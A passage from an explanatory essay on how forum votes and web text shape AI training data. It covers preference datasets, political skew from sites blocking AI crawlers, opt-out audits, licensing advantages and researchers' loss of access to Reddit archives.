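Votes then became preference data, which are pairs of answers labeled to show which one people preferred. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ranked Stack Exchange answers by their votes, with extra credit for the answer the asker had accepted. They used pairs of these answers, along with pairs from Reddit and Wikipedia, to prepare a model for learning from human raters.

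Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, partly because older comments have had longer to collect them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, removes this advantage by including a pair only if the higher-scoring comment is no older than the other. The scores still reflect users' liking for jokes and for answers they agree with.

Delphi, a 2021 research system from the Allen Institute for AI, gave moral judgments on everyday situations. Many of the situations in its training data came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Paid crowdworkers supplied the judgments, so Reddit's users had much more influence on which situations Delphi was trained on than on how it judged them.

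These examples no longer reflect the main practice at large developers, which have since relied mostly on paid raters, written principles and models that grade other models. In 2022, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write and rank answers for InstructGPT, and Anthropic published a method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles. Developers don't publish their full recipes, so forum votes may still play some part. If all Reddit users stopped voting, the main effect on a new chatbot's manners would probably come through the text it was trained on, and later training could correct some of that effect.

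### Whose views remain in the text

Forums never represented the public very well. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30, and other surveys in which women and girls made up no more than 15% of Wikipedia's editors. A change in who contributes could reduce or worsen this imbalance. The Stack Overflow research described earlier shows how experienced the missing contributors were, but not their age, sex or opinions.

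There is some evidence that the choice of training text affects the opinions a model expresses. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues gave small models extra training on left-wing or right-wing news and Reddit discussions, then had them answer a political questionnaire. The models' answers tended to shift toward the political leaning of the text, though most shifts were small. These models had not had the later training that teaches commercial chatbots how to handle political questions.

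Selective withdrawal is already changing the mix of political text, at least among websites that block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared 3,668 news outlets, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

| News outlets | Share that block OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
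| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

They found a milder version of this pattern across a wider set of 15,200 sites, sorted by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan ones. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the two groups blocked Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive supplies many training corpora, at almost the same low rate.

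Between 2020 and 2025, the share of text from strongly partisan sites in FineWeb, an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the rise, but a rough calculation shows that it could account for most of it. Suppose that all the other text came from balanced sites, and that each group lost text in proportion to the share of its sites that block OpenAI:

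(27.7 × 0.93) / (27.7 × 0.93 + 72.3 × 0.815) = 30.4%

The calculation gives large and small sites equal weight and uses OpenAI's crawler in place of Common Crawl's, so the close match is partly luck. American politics also changed a lot in those five years, and partisan sites may have published more.

The share of FineWeb that an automatic grader classified as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, so the corpus did not get worse in every respect. The share of text from outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, a large relative drop, though such text was always a tiny part of the corpus.

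The idea that contributors leaving forums will change models' values in a similar way is only an inference. For this to happen, the people who leave would need to have different views from those who stay, enough of their posts would have to be missing to alter a very large corpus, and the difference would have to survive later training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured corpora rather than models' opinions, and Feng and colleagues changed the text far more abruptly than a gradual loss of contributors would.

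Training corpora might also become dated. A corpus with many old Reddit posts and few new ones would keep the attitudes of the 2010s while people's attitudes changed. This too is an inference. Posts that marketers write to influence AI answers could change what a model recommends well before any such drift became visible.

### Who can still train on closed text

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) gave the first broad picture of how quickly websites were closing to AI developers. It examined 14,000 sites behind three open training corpora. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites whose robots.txt files fully blocked at least one major AI or archiving crawler. By April 2024, the figure was 5% to 7% overall and 20% to 33% among the largest sources, with news sites, forums and social media closing fastest. Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt, restricting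 crawling or AI use for 45% of the text in one corpus, C4.

Later audits have counted different things, so their results don't form a trend:

| Audit | Date of the data | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Text in three corpora | 5–7% restricted |
| Fan and colleagues | January 2025 | Text in FineWeb-Edu, an educational part of FineWeb | 8% restricted |
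| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | The million most visited sites | 10.6% block OpenAI's training crawler |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five European countries | 0.70–3.82% opt out |

The low figures in the last row come from *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), which counted ordinary websites as well as popular ones. A small shop's owner is less likely to have thought about AI crawlers than a newspaper publisher. The figures miss some opt-outs because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block it. A random sample from the Slovak registry suggested that about a third of that country's opt-outs were missing.

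Many site owners who had opted out did not make that choice themselves. In the Czech Republic, default settings from website platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs. When a company turned the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. Forum contributors have even less control, because the company that owns the forum writes one robots.txt file for the whole site.

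Obeying opt-outs seems to have little direct effect on a model's general knowledge. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on all of FineWeb-Edu and another on only the pages whose sites still allowed crawling. The first averaged 42.5% on ten benchmarks and the second 42.8%, a difference too small to mean much. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well left the average at 42.6%. But the models lost some ability to handle facts from tables and lists and to resist false claims, and removing medical publishers hurt their knowledge of medicine.

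Fan and colleagues think copying explains why the loss of news mattered so little, since other sites republish articles and repeat the same facts. They also looked for Stack Exchange text in the permitted pages but mostly found shared references to other websites instead of republished posts. A forum answer may therefore be harder to recover than a news story once its site closes. None of the ten benchmarks tests code writing, so the nearly equal scores don't show how much the loss of programming answers mattered.

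A company with a licence can often use text that its competitors can't. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *Le Monde*, the *Washington Post* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others, which they attribute to licensing agreements. Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI give those two companies similar access to its forums. Companies with popular chatbots also have their own users' conversations, including many questions that people would once have asked in public.

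Public datasets reduce the advantage of developers who collected the web early. By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than a fifth of the text FineWeb-Edu gathered before 2024. Anyone can still download the dataset, so a newcomer can get much of the older material. For recent text, a newcomer needs a licence, a large audience or a willingness to ignore robots.txt, which is only a request.

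When site owners block AI companies, archives and researchers often lose access too. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a robots.txt file can't state a price or distinguish use in training from use in a live answer, and more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes. A site that blocks such a bot to prevent training may also disappear from search results. Longpre and colleagues found that, among C4's largest sources, sites supplying 13.3% of the text blocked Common Crawl, the same share as blocked Anthropic.

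Researchers who used to rely on Pushshift's archive of Reddit now have to collect posts themselves. *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) describes a tool that records new posts and what moderators do to them. The tool can't recover posts that moderators removed before a study began. Reddit allows each user of its API 144,000 requests a day, so even if every request returned 100 posts, copying the site's 27 billion posts and comments would take about five years. Reddit also forbids researchers to train models on the data without permission. The tool will stop working when public API access ends in March 2027 unless Reddit makes an exception for researchers.
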